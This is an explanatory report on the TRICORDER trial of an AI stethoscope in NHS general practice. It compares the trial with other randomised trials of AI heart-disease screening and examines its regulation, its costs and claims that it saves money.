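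Kelshiker and colleagues planned to count the diagnostic tests patients had in each group. The steering committee was due to check the figures at its six-month review and could step in if the difference between the groups affected patients' safety, although the protocol sets no threshold for this. The planned feedback emails to practices also required monthly counts of positive results and referrals.

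The trial's abstract includes none of these figures, and neither Medcalf nor the commentators on the full paper give any. The public accounts of the trial therefore don't show the size of the burden on blood-test services and scan clinics.

The number of false alerts was probably small for most practices, because they used the device so little. If specificity was 90%, the 12,725 examinations produced about 1,250 false alerts for low ejection fraction, or an average of 13 per practice over the year. At the American specificity of 78.3%, the average would have been about 28. The busiest practice, with roughly 2,400 examinations, would have had between 235 and 510 false alerts, depending on which specificity applied.

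These numbers would grow with use. A practice that examined 20 patients a week would get between 100 and 220 false alerts a year for low ejection fraction alone. GPs' low use of the stethoscope in the trial limited its chance to find disease, but also meant fewer follow-up scans. The trial is therefore a poor guide to the workload if GPs used the device as often as the investigators hoped. The fairest way to estimate that workload would be to compare the number of blood tests and scans across all patients in the two randomised groups, and then separately at the practices that used the stethoscope most.

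## Other randomised trials of AI for finding heart disease

In TRICORDER, practices with the AI stethoscope found no more heart failure than the control practices. But in three other randomised trials, one of which used the same stethoscope, AI results increased the number of patients found to have a weak heart across the whole AI group. Pillay and some of the TRICORDER investigators blame much of their trial's result on the device's poor fit with patient records and daily work. The other trials allow a rough check of that explanation.

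### EAGLE in American primary care

Pillay's main example of successful integration is EAGLE, which the Mayo Clinic ran between August 2019 and March 2020. The researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams to receive AI results or continue with usual care, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021). They followed 22,641 adults who had no known heart failure and were having an ECG anyway. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* reports that the software analysed the ECGs in both groups, but only clinicians in the AI group saw its results.

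The researchers counted new diagnoses of an ejection fraction of 50% or lower within 90 days, a looser definition than the stethoscope's cut-off of 40%. Clinicians diagnosed 2.1% of patients in the AI group and 1.6% in the control group, an odds ratio of 1.32. The abstract gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.61, but *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.08 to 1.61. The second interval fits the published p value of 0.007, so 1.01 is probably a misprint.

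The difference is about 5 extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients, or nearly 60 in the AI group. The software flagged 6% of patients. Clinicians with AI results ordered scans for 49.6% of flagged patients and diagnosed 19.5%, compared with 38.1% and 14.5% in the control group. That means about 80 more scans and 35 more diagnoses among roughly 700 flagged patients. The other extra diagnoses were in patients the software had not flagged, so they may reflect chance, rounding or clinicians' greater alertness. Across all patients, similar shares had a scan (19.2% in the AI group and 18.2% in the control group).

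EAGLE is a weaker example of integration than Pillay suggests, because the alerts reached clinicians by email. For *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 29 clinicians from the teams that had followed the AI's advice most and least often. The software put a report in the patient's record, but security problems, medical-device regulations and technical barriers kept the alerts out of the record. Clinicians rarely opened the report after getting the email, and some could not remember where to find it. Yet Yao, McCoy and colleagues (2019) describe in *Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening* how they developed the report over several rounds with advice from physicians.

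The clinicians' complaints resembled those in TRICORDER. One said that the emails made the work "very difficult because it's not linked to the chart". Alerts often arrived outside appointments, and one clinician described having to fit in an extra half-hour phone call. The stethoscope was more convenient in this respect, because it gave its result while the patient was still in the room. The alerts also went to the primary care clinician even if a hospital department had ordered the ECG, which left some clinicians unsure who was responsible.

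EAGLE sent weekly reminder emails to clinicians who neither ordered a scan nor gave a reason for not doing so, according to *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*. Clinicians told Barry and colleagues that the reminders were irritating and confusing, but the reminders may have helped to get patients scanned. TRICORDER's practices were due to get only a summary every six months.

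### On-screen alerts in a Taiwanese hospital

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a later trial in which alerts did appear in the hospital's own computer system. The trial included 13,631 inpatients whose doctors were not cardiologists. As in EAGLE, the software read ECGs that patients were already having. The researchers divided patients into two groups by medical record number, and doctors saw an on-screen alert only for high-risk patients in the AI group.

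Within 30 days, doctors newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or lower in 1.5% of the AI group and 1.1% of the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of diagnosis in the two groups, was 1.50 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.03). The increase was clearest in patients with an ejection fraction of 31–40%, so the extra cases included some well below the 50% cutoff. Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly between the groups.

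Among high-risk patients, doctors scanned 231 of 629 in the AI group and 248 of 583 in the control group. They found a low ejection fraction in 34.2% of the scans in the AI group and 20.2% of those in the control group. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* concludes that the alerts prompted doctors to test the right patients rather than to test more patients.

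That explanation is incomplete, because an alert that marks all these patients as high risk does not obviously help a doctor choose among them. Cardiologists may have made the choice, as they saw 29.3% of the high-risk patients in the AI group compared with 23.5% in the control group. However, Tsai and colleagues did not decide to analyse consultations until they had looked at the data. The AI group may also have had somewhat more undiagnosed disease by chance.

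### The same stethoscope in Nigerian maternity care

The trial closest to TRICORDER in its equipment took place at six Nigerian teaching hospitals. It screened for weakness of the heart muscle, which pregnancy can bring on or reveal, and whose symptoms are easily mistaken for those of pregnancy itself. In *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population*, Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues (2024) randomised 1,232 women who were pregnant or had given birth within the past year, and analysed data from 1,195 of them.

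The research team took three recordings from every woman in the AI group with the Eko DUO, two at different positions on the chest and one with her hands on the electrodes. A positive result on any of the three counted as positive, and the phone app showed it immediately. The women also had a standard ECG, which a separate algorithm read later. Every woman in the AI group had an echocardiogram at the start of the study, while women in the control group had one only if their doctor ordered it.

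The team found an ejection fraction below 50% in 24 of the 587 women screened with the stethoscope, compared with 12 of the 608 in the control group (odds ratio 2.12, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 4.27). Two fewer cases in the AI group would have made this result non-significant. The standard ECG algorithm identified 20 women, which was not significantly more than in the control group.

The scans make it hard to credit the AI with the whole difference. To avoid counting cases that only the planned scan had found, Adedinsewo and colleagues counted a case in the AI group only if the stethoscope had also flagged the woman. But the algorithm missed just one case, so this rule only lowered the total from 25 to 24. Scanning every woman without using AI would have found all 25. Some women in the control group never had a scan, possibly because they would have had to pay for it, and some of them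 probably had a weak heart that nobody detected.

The trial shows that the stethoscope could greatly reduce the number of women who need scanning. At the first visit it flagged 122 women, including 22 of the 23 with an ejection fraction below 50%. The trial doesn't show how many of the 122 would have had a scan if the researchers had left the decision to doctors and patients. Some of the cases may not have been new, because the researchers did not exclude women already diagnosed with a weak heart.

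Twelve women died in the AI group, compared with three in the control group. Adedinsewo and colleagues attribute most of the difference to kidney failure, infections and unknown causes, and suggest that they may have heard about more of the deaths in the group they saw more often. They reported no serious harm related to taking part. The numbers are small, but they don't support the idea that finding more heart disease improved survival.

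Several investigators in both EAGLE and the Nigerian trial declared financial interests in the AI technology, according to Hadida Barzilai and colleagues.

### A similar split in English general practice

An earlier English trial, PULsE-AI, also found a benefit among tested patients but not across the whole AI group. It had 23,745 participants in six general practices and used machine learning to select people at high risk of undiagnosed atrial fibrillation for testing. Hadida Barzilai and colleagues report that 5.63% of high-risk people in the AI group were diagnosed with atrial fibrillation or related rhythm problems, compared with 4.93% in the control group. The odds ratio was 1.15, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 1.73, so the trial did not show a benefit. Among those who had the tests, the figure was 9.41% and the odds ratio was 2.24.

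People who had the test may have differed from those who did not, as in TRICORDER's matched comparison. The reviewers give both results in their text, but their summary table lists only the comparison of 9.41% with 4.93%. They also describe AI's benefits in primary care screening as consistent, but the randomised result from PULsE-AI does not support this.

### Pooled results and newer trials

*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined EAGLE with the Taiwanese and Nigerian trials. It estimated that AI raised diagnoses of low ejection fraction by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), or one extra case for every 204 people screened. The paper rates the certainty of this evidence as high in the text but low in the table. The lower rating seems fairer, because the trials differed from one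 another and the Nigerian researchers arranged scans for their trial.

They also give EAGLE's intracluster correlation as 0.0017, about a sixth of the figure that TRICORDER's investigators took from EAGLE when planning their trial. Their analysis covers only trials in which AI read a standard ECG, so TRICORDER is not eligible. In the Nigerian trial, however, only the stethoscope significantly increased the number of cases found. The pooled estimate is therefore weak evidence of how the stethoscope would perform in general practice.

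When Ahmed and colleagues updated their search in September 2026, they found no further eligible trials, and two trials under way, AIM ECG-AI and ELEGANT, had not reported results. The American Heart Association's *#ScientificSessions26 Late-Breaking Science announced* (2026) lists a November session on AI diagnosis with validation studies and a randomised trial of using AI to help read heart scans, but no randomised trial of using AI to find undiagnosed patients in routine care. Another trial is testing EchoNext, an algorithm that screens ECGs for structural heart disease, in eight emergency departments. It is due to end in 2026, according to Physics World.

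*Automated Alerts to Improve Timely Evaluation and Treatment of Valvular Heart Disease* describes ALERT, a recent trial of a later step in care. Researchers randomised 765 American clinicians to receive or not receive alerts about serious valve disease already visible on an echocardiogram. The alerts led to more timely assessment and treatment, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *ALERT Study of Integrated EHR Platform Addresses Health Disparities* (2026). Tempus AI sponsored the trial and funded it with the device maker Medtronic. The result suggests that electronic alerts can get clinicians to act on a known problem, but the trial did not test whether AI finds new patients.

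### Does integration explain the difference?

The table compares TRICORDER with the three trials in which diagnoses rose.

| | EAGLE | Taiwan | Nigeria | TRICORDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People counted | Adults having an ECG | Inpatients having an ECG | Pregnant women and new mothers in the study | Everyone registered with a practice |
| What started the AI test | Software, automatically | Software, automatically | The study protocol | A clinician's choice |
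| How the result arrived | Email, plus a report in the record | On-screen alert | Phone app | Phone app |
| Who arranged scans | Clinicians | Clinicians | Researchers, for the whole AI group | Clinicians, after a blood test |
| What counted | Ejection fraction of 50% or lower | Ejection fraction of 50% or lower | Ejection fraction below 50% | Any type of heart failure |
| Result, AI group and control group | 2.1% and 1.6% | 1.5% and 1.1% | 4.1% and 2.0% | Rate ratio of 0.94 |

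Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, credit the American and Taiwanese results to AI "embedded in routine clinical workflows". This is true of the testing, because no one had to make an extra recording, but less true of how clinicians got the results. EAGLE increased diagnoses using emails that clinicians disliked, and the Nigerian researchers used the same kind of phone app as TRICORDER. The Taiwanese alerts appeared on screen and had a somewhat larger effect than EAGLE's emails, but the intervals overlap and the patients were very different.

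Software that runs automatically can also fail to increase diagnoses. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* describes a trial of an algorithm that searched health records for signs of dementia. The diagnosis rate was 10.3% with the algorithm alone and 12.4% with usual care. It rose to 15.4% only when the researchers combined the algorithm with a patient questionnaire.

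The choice of endpoint explains some of the difference between the heart trials' results. TRICORDER counted every type of heart failure, so a rise in low-ejection-fraction cases as large as EAGLE's would have raised its total by only about 16%. But TRICORDER's confidence interval rules out even that increase. EAGLE's endpoint was also easier to reach, because a patient with an ejection fraction of 45% and no symptoms counted as a new case, whereas TRICORDER required a recorded diagnosis of heart failure.

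Researchers arranged the scans in the Nigerian trial, which can explain much of its result but not the results from the United States or Taiwan, where clinicians decided whom to scan. Bollmann and colleagues note that about half of the flagged patients in those two trials had no further investigation. Even so, EAGLE's emails recommended that clinicians consider a scan straight away, whereas TRICORDER's guideline called for a blood test and then a referral, which gave patients more chances to drop out.

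The largest difference between EAGLE and TRICORDER is the share of patients counted in the results who had the AI test. In EAGLE, software read an ECG for every patient, and these patients were already at fairly high risk. Clinicians who did not see the AI results still diagnosed 1.6% of their patients within 90 days, about seven times the share of TRICORDER's control patients diagnosed with heart failure in a year. TRICORDER's clinicians examined at most 1.8% of their registered patients with the stethoscope. If those 12,725 examinations had produced extra diagnoses at EAGLE's rate of 5 per 1,000, total diagnoses would have risen by about 64, or 5%. The investigators had hoped for a 22% increase, which such low use made very unlikely.

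It doesn't fully explain the result, because TRICORDER's confidence interval allows for only about 26 extra diagnoses. The two trials' results would be consistent if no more than about 40% of the extra patients found in EAGLE would have met TRICORDER's stricter requirement of a heart failure diagnosis. That is plausible, since EAGLE did not require patients to have symptoms to be counted. If the share was higher, each stethoscope examination found fewer new patients, on average, than each ECG in EAGLE.

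## Cost, approval and plans for wider use in the NHS

NHS practices can already use the AI stethoscope legally, but there seems to be no national decision to pay for it. The saving that its supporters usually quote, about £2,400 per patient, depends on diagnosing people in the community instead of in hospital, and TRICORDER found no shift towards community diagnosis.

### UK marking and US clearance

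In the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues write that the stethoscope and its algorithms have UKCA marks as Class IIa medical devices. Class IIa is the second lowest of the four risk classes the UK uses for most medical devices. An independent organisation called an approved body checks the manufacturer's evidence that a Class IIa device is safe and works as described. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) registers devices and monitors problems, but doesn't normally assess Class IIa devices itself. The investigators therefore overstate the agency's role when they write of "full regulatory (MHRA) approval".

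The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Eko's low ejection fraction tool on 28 March 2024, five months after the first practices had joined the trial. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2024) records the decision as "substantially equivalent", which means the tool is about as safe and effective as one already on the market, in this case an Anumana algorithm that looks for a low ejection fraction in 12-lead hospital ECGs. Eko had to show that its differences from that product raised no new safety or effectiveness issues, but not that doctors with the tool diagnose more patients or that those patients live longer.

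The clearance also adds little to the evidence on accuracy. Eko tested the tool on 2,960 patients in the United States and 496 in India, according to the FDA summary republished by Innolitics. Guo and colleagues also studied 2,960 American patients, and the number of patients used for training matches too, so these are almost certainly the same people. Adding the Indian patients lowered the sensitivity from 77.5% to 74.7%. Subtracting the American results suggests that the tool detected only about 70% of low ejection fractions at the Indian site, though that estimate comes from roughly 120 patients.

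The FDA cleared the tool for adults at risk of heart failure, such as those with diabetes, high blood pressure, obesity or coronary artery disease. The clearance summary describes a positive result as a reason for further tests, not a diagnosis. These conditions don't bind NHS doctors, who have to follow the purpose declared for the UK mark. But examining every adult who visits a practice, as Kelshiker suggested during the rollout, would go beyond the use the FDA cleared. The clearance also covers only recordings from the Eko DUO, so Eko would normally need a new clearance to use the tool with another stethoscope.

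### The plan for Wales, South London and Sussex

Digital Health reported on 3 September 2025 that GP practices in Wales, South London and Sussex were due to get the stethoscope. Eko Health repeated the plan six days later. Neither gave the number of practices, a start date or a budget, or named an NHS body that had agreed to pay. The Welsh part of the plan may not have been new, because the investigators had originally meant to include North Wales in the trial.

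There seems to be no public report, up to December 2026, that any practice has received the stethoscope under this plan or that anyone has cancelled the plan. Digital Health did not mention the plan in its February 2026 article on the Lancet paper. Eko Health's *Newsroom* lists no UK expansion among the company's announcements up to May 2026. Small local projects may have gone ahead without publicity. The Lancet result may have made NHS managers more cautious, but none seems to have said so.

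The device is less widely used than some official accounts suggest. In June 2025, NHS Digital's *AI stethoscope revolutionises heart failure diagnosis* (2025) described surgeries "across the country" as trialling it, with more than 3 million patients involved. The trial's two groups had about 1.55 million registered patients in total, and clinicians examined at most 12,725 of them with the device. The 3 million figure probably comes from O'Hare's launch article, which gave it as the number of patients at the practices the team hoped to recruit.

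Individual clinicians can buy a newer Eko model, the CORE 500, without an NHS decision. According to MobiHealthNews' *Eko Health Expands Digital Stethoscope Platform to UK Market*, the company sells the stethoscope and its software membership to UK clinicians through its website and Amazon. The purchase doesn't include the training or local guideline that practices had in the trial.

### NICE and NHS England

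NICE does not seem to have assessed the AI stethoscope. Kelshiker and colleagues had hoped NICE would recommend it, and designed the trial to meet NICE's evidence standards for digital health technologies and to support buying the device across the NHS.

The closest NICE guidance covers AI software that measures and reports echocardiograms. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted echocardiography analysis and reporting* (2026) found "not enough evidence to support funding" such software for heart failure in the NHS. Hospitals can still get the software through the manufacturer, research projects or money from outside the core NHS budget. NICE asked for evidence on the time the software saves, how many appointments a clinic can fit into a day and how long patients wait.

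Some of these products have regulatory marks of the same class as the stethoscope's or higher. NICE's *Information about the technologies* lists Ligence Heart as Class IIa and Us2.ai as Class IIb. (Us2.ai's maker, EKO Pte Ltd, does not make the stethoscope.) A mark allows the NHS to use a product but is not a reason to pay for it. NICE might judge the stethoscope differently because of its large randomised trial, but the trial's main result would not count in its favour.

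The AI stethoscope does not seem to have a national programme like those the NHS is funding for other kinds of AI. Digital Health reports that the government has promised £20 million to extend AI chest X-ray tools to every NHS trust in England by 2029. NHS England is also supporting a national rollout of software that writes notes from conversations with patients, according to NHS Surrey and Sussex. An NHS study found that this software let clinicians spend nearly a quarter more of their time with patients, whereas the stethoscope gave GPs extra work in the TRICORDER trial.

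### Where the £2,400 saving comes from

At the trial's launch, Bächtiger and Kelshiker told O'Hare that using the tool in primary care could save £2,400 per patient by "eliminating the potential need for an emergency room visit". NHS Digital repeated the claim and projected savings of £100 million if practices nationwide adopted the device. In the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues rounded the figure to £2,500 and applied it to "every patient diagnosed with heart failure" in the community.

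The estimate comes from the team's own 2023 study of patients in North West London, which did not involve the stethoscope. Bachtiger and colleagues matched 8,582 people diagnosed in the community with 8,582 diagnosed in hospital. They added up what the NHS spent on each group from diagnosis, over a median of about two and a half years. The table shows the average cost per patient.

| Type of care | Diagnosed in the community | Diagnosed in hospital | Difference |
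|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned admissions | £8,714 | £10,804 | £2,090 |
| Planned admissions | £3,755 | £4,407 | £652 |
| Outpatient appointments | £4,901 | £5,341 | £440 |
| Emergency department | £419 | £472 | £53 |
| Primary care | £9,508 | £8,759 | −£749 |
| Total | £27,298 | £29,783 | £2,485 |

Most of the saving comes from unplanned hospital admissions. Emergency department visits account for only £53 of it, so they can't explain the saving in the way the launch article and NHS Digital suggest. Patients diagnosed in the community cost more in primary care, as one would expect if GPs were managing their condition.

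The published spread of costs implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly £1,600 to £3,400. A larger uncertainty than chance is whether the place of diagnosis caused the difference. The researchers matched patients on age, sex, deprivation, several illnesses and previous NHS costs, but they had no direct measure of how severe the heart failure was. They acknowledge that the hospital group may have included more people with severe disease, who would have cost more wherever they were diagnosed.

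The hospital group's costs may also include the admission during which doctors found the heart failure. Many of these patients had gone into hospital for another reason, and an earlier diagnosis of heart failure would not have prevented an admission for a broken hip, for example. However, the totals understate the difference in cost per month of life, because more of the hospital group died in the first two years and patients who die early have less time to run up costs.

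### Why the saving does not apply to the trial

Even if the place of diagnosis accounted for the whole £2,485, the NHS would save that amount only for each patient diagnosed in the community instead of in hospital. Bachtiger and colleagues apply the figure this way in their example of 10,000 new patients. Reducing the share diagnosed in hospital from 70% to 60% would move 1,000 diagnoses into the community and save about £2.5 million.

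Kelshiker and colleagues found no such move in TRICORDER, so the same calculation gives a saving of zero. Multiplying the £2,485 by the number of patients examined would also be wrong, because most of them did not have heart failure. If a GP finds heart failure in someone who would not have gone to hospital for years, the NHS will probably spend more at first on scans, drugs and appointments, though this may be well worth doing for the patient's health.

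The £100 million projection also requires an implausibly large effect. At a saving of £2,400 per patient, about 42,000 patients would have to be diagnosed in the community instead of in hospital. Bachtiger and colleagues put the number of new heart failure cases in the UK at 60,000 a year. If hospitals diagnosed 80% of them, as the investigators said at the launch, the stethoscope would have to shift nearly nine in ten of those diagnoses to the community. If the true share is about half, as later English records suggest, hospitals would not make enough diagnoses in a year to produce the saving. NHS Digital doesn't state how many years the projection covers.

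### What the device and software cost

The UK retailer Venacava sells the stethoscope for £249.99 before VAT and offers separate NHS prices on request (*Eko DUO Portable ECG + Digital Electronic Stethoscope*). It may not stay on sale for long. The American retailer Medisave lists it at $349 but marks it as sold out and discontinued (*Eko DUO Portable ECG + Digital Electronic Stethoscope*), and Eko Health no longer recommends it for its software plans.

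Replacing the trial's stethoscope with a newer model would not be straightforward. The CORE 500 also records an ECG and costs £399.99 before VAT, according to Venacava's *Eko CORE 500™ Digital Stethoscope*. *Eko Health Launches CORE 300* (Pennic, 2026) describes a model launched in October 2026 that detects structural murmurs. But Eko Health says that detecting atrial fibrillation requires the CORE 500, so the CORE 300 could not do all three of the trial's tests.

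An individual membership for Eko Health's software costs $119.99 a year, which would have come to about $117,000 a year for all 972 clinical users in the trial. The membership covers murmurs and atrial fibrillation, but not low ejection fraction, a sign of a weak heart. Eko Health says that test comes with SENSORA, its product for health systems, and buyers have to ask for a price. SENSORA is the American name for the technology that Eko Health supplied for TRICORDER.

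Nobody outside the company and its customers can work out the full cost per extra diagnosis without a price for SENSORA. The trial's central estimate was also that the stethoscope added no heart failure diagnoses, so a cost per extra diagnosis can't be calculated from it. The hardware price does give a minimum under the most favourable assumption of about 26 extra diagnoses, the upper end of the trial's confidence interval. At three to six devices for each of the 96 practices, the stethoscopes would have cost £72,000 to £144,000 at the retail price, or roughly £2,800 to £5,500 per extra diagnosis for the stethoscopes alone. Using them for several years would reduce this, but software, training, GPs' time, blood tests and scans would add to it.

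The stethoscopes are cheap enough that a small effect could pay for them. If moving one diagnosis out of hospital saved £2,485, the savings from between 29 and 58 such patients across all 96 practices would cover the retail price. The trial did not find a change of that size, but it was not precise enough to rule one out. The software could also easily cost more than the stethoscopes.

A fee for each test could add up quickly. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals about $136 for each AI assessment of an outpatient ECG (Hodson, 2026, *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights*). At that rate, the trial's 12,725 examinations would have cost about $1.7 million. The NHS would surely negotiate a different price, but it would have to decide whether to pay per examination, per clinician or per practice.

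### The missing cost analysis

The investigators planned a cost-consequence analysis, which lists costs and health outcomes separately instead of combining them into one figure. Kelshiker and colleagues give no cost results in the Lancet abstract, but the analysis may appear in a separate paper.

Comparing total NHS spending in the two groups would probably not show whether the stethoscope saves money. If it had moved 100 diagnoses out of hospital and saved £2,485 each time, the total would be about £250,000, or 35p for each patient registered with a stethoscope practice. Ordinary variation in healthcare costs would hide a difference that small. Comparing only patients newly diagnosed with heart failure would make the difference easier to detect, but if the stethoscope changed who received a diagnosis, the two groups would no longer be alike. The most useful figures might be what the stethoscope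 practices spent on devices, software and training, and how many extra blood tests and scans their patients had.

### What a commissioner would need before buying

In England, a local commissioner, an NHS body that chooses which services to fund in its area, would normally make the decision. It would first need a firm price and a guarantee that the stethoscope and all three algorithms would remain available throughout the contract. It would also have to check where Eko keeps patients' recordings. Eko Health's *Eko+ FAQ* states that the company stores members' data only in the United States, although a contract for a health system could have different terms.

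Clinicians in the trial wanted the results to go straight into the patient record. Only one of Eko Health's five plans, presumably SENSORA, includes a connection to electronic health records. A connection built for American hospitals may not work with the software in an English GP practice, so commissioners should ask to see it file results in one of their practices before signing a contract.

The commissioner would also have to decide which patients to test. The American list of risk factors is too broad to settle this, because a large share of older adults have high blood pressure or obesity. If each practice examined 300 higher-risk patients a year, and 5% of them had an undiagnosed low ejection fraction, each would get about 74 alerts at the accuracy Guo and colleagues measured, of which about 12 would be correct. Across 100 practices, this would lead to about 7,400 extra blood tests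 a year, followed by scans for everyone with a raised result.

Local clinics would need capacity for those scans. NICE's *AI in Echocardiography* (2025) describes waits of more than six weeks and pressure on echocardiography services. NICE had hoped AI might relieve some of that pressure, but it later decided not to support routine funding, so this is unlikely to happen soon. If the clinics are already full, finding more patients with suspected heart failure will make everyone wait longer.

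Above all, a commissioner would need evidence that the device changes what happens to patients when practices use it under these improved conditions, which Eko has not yet shown. Rosalie McDonough, its director of medical affairs, told Hodson in July 2026 that the company's "ultimate goal would be to show improved patient outcomes".

The proposed expansion to Wales, South London and Sussex could help provide that evidence. If the NHS can't supply every practice at once, it could choose at random which ones get the stethoscope first and compare them with those still waiting. The main measures should be new diagnoses of heart failure with a low ejection fraction, diagnoses made during unplanned admissions, and the number of scans. The contract could let the NHS stop paying for practices that no longer use the device, so that Eko would share the cost if use fell as it did in TRICORDER.
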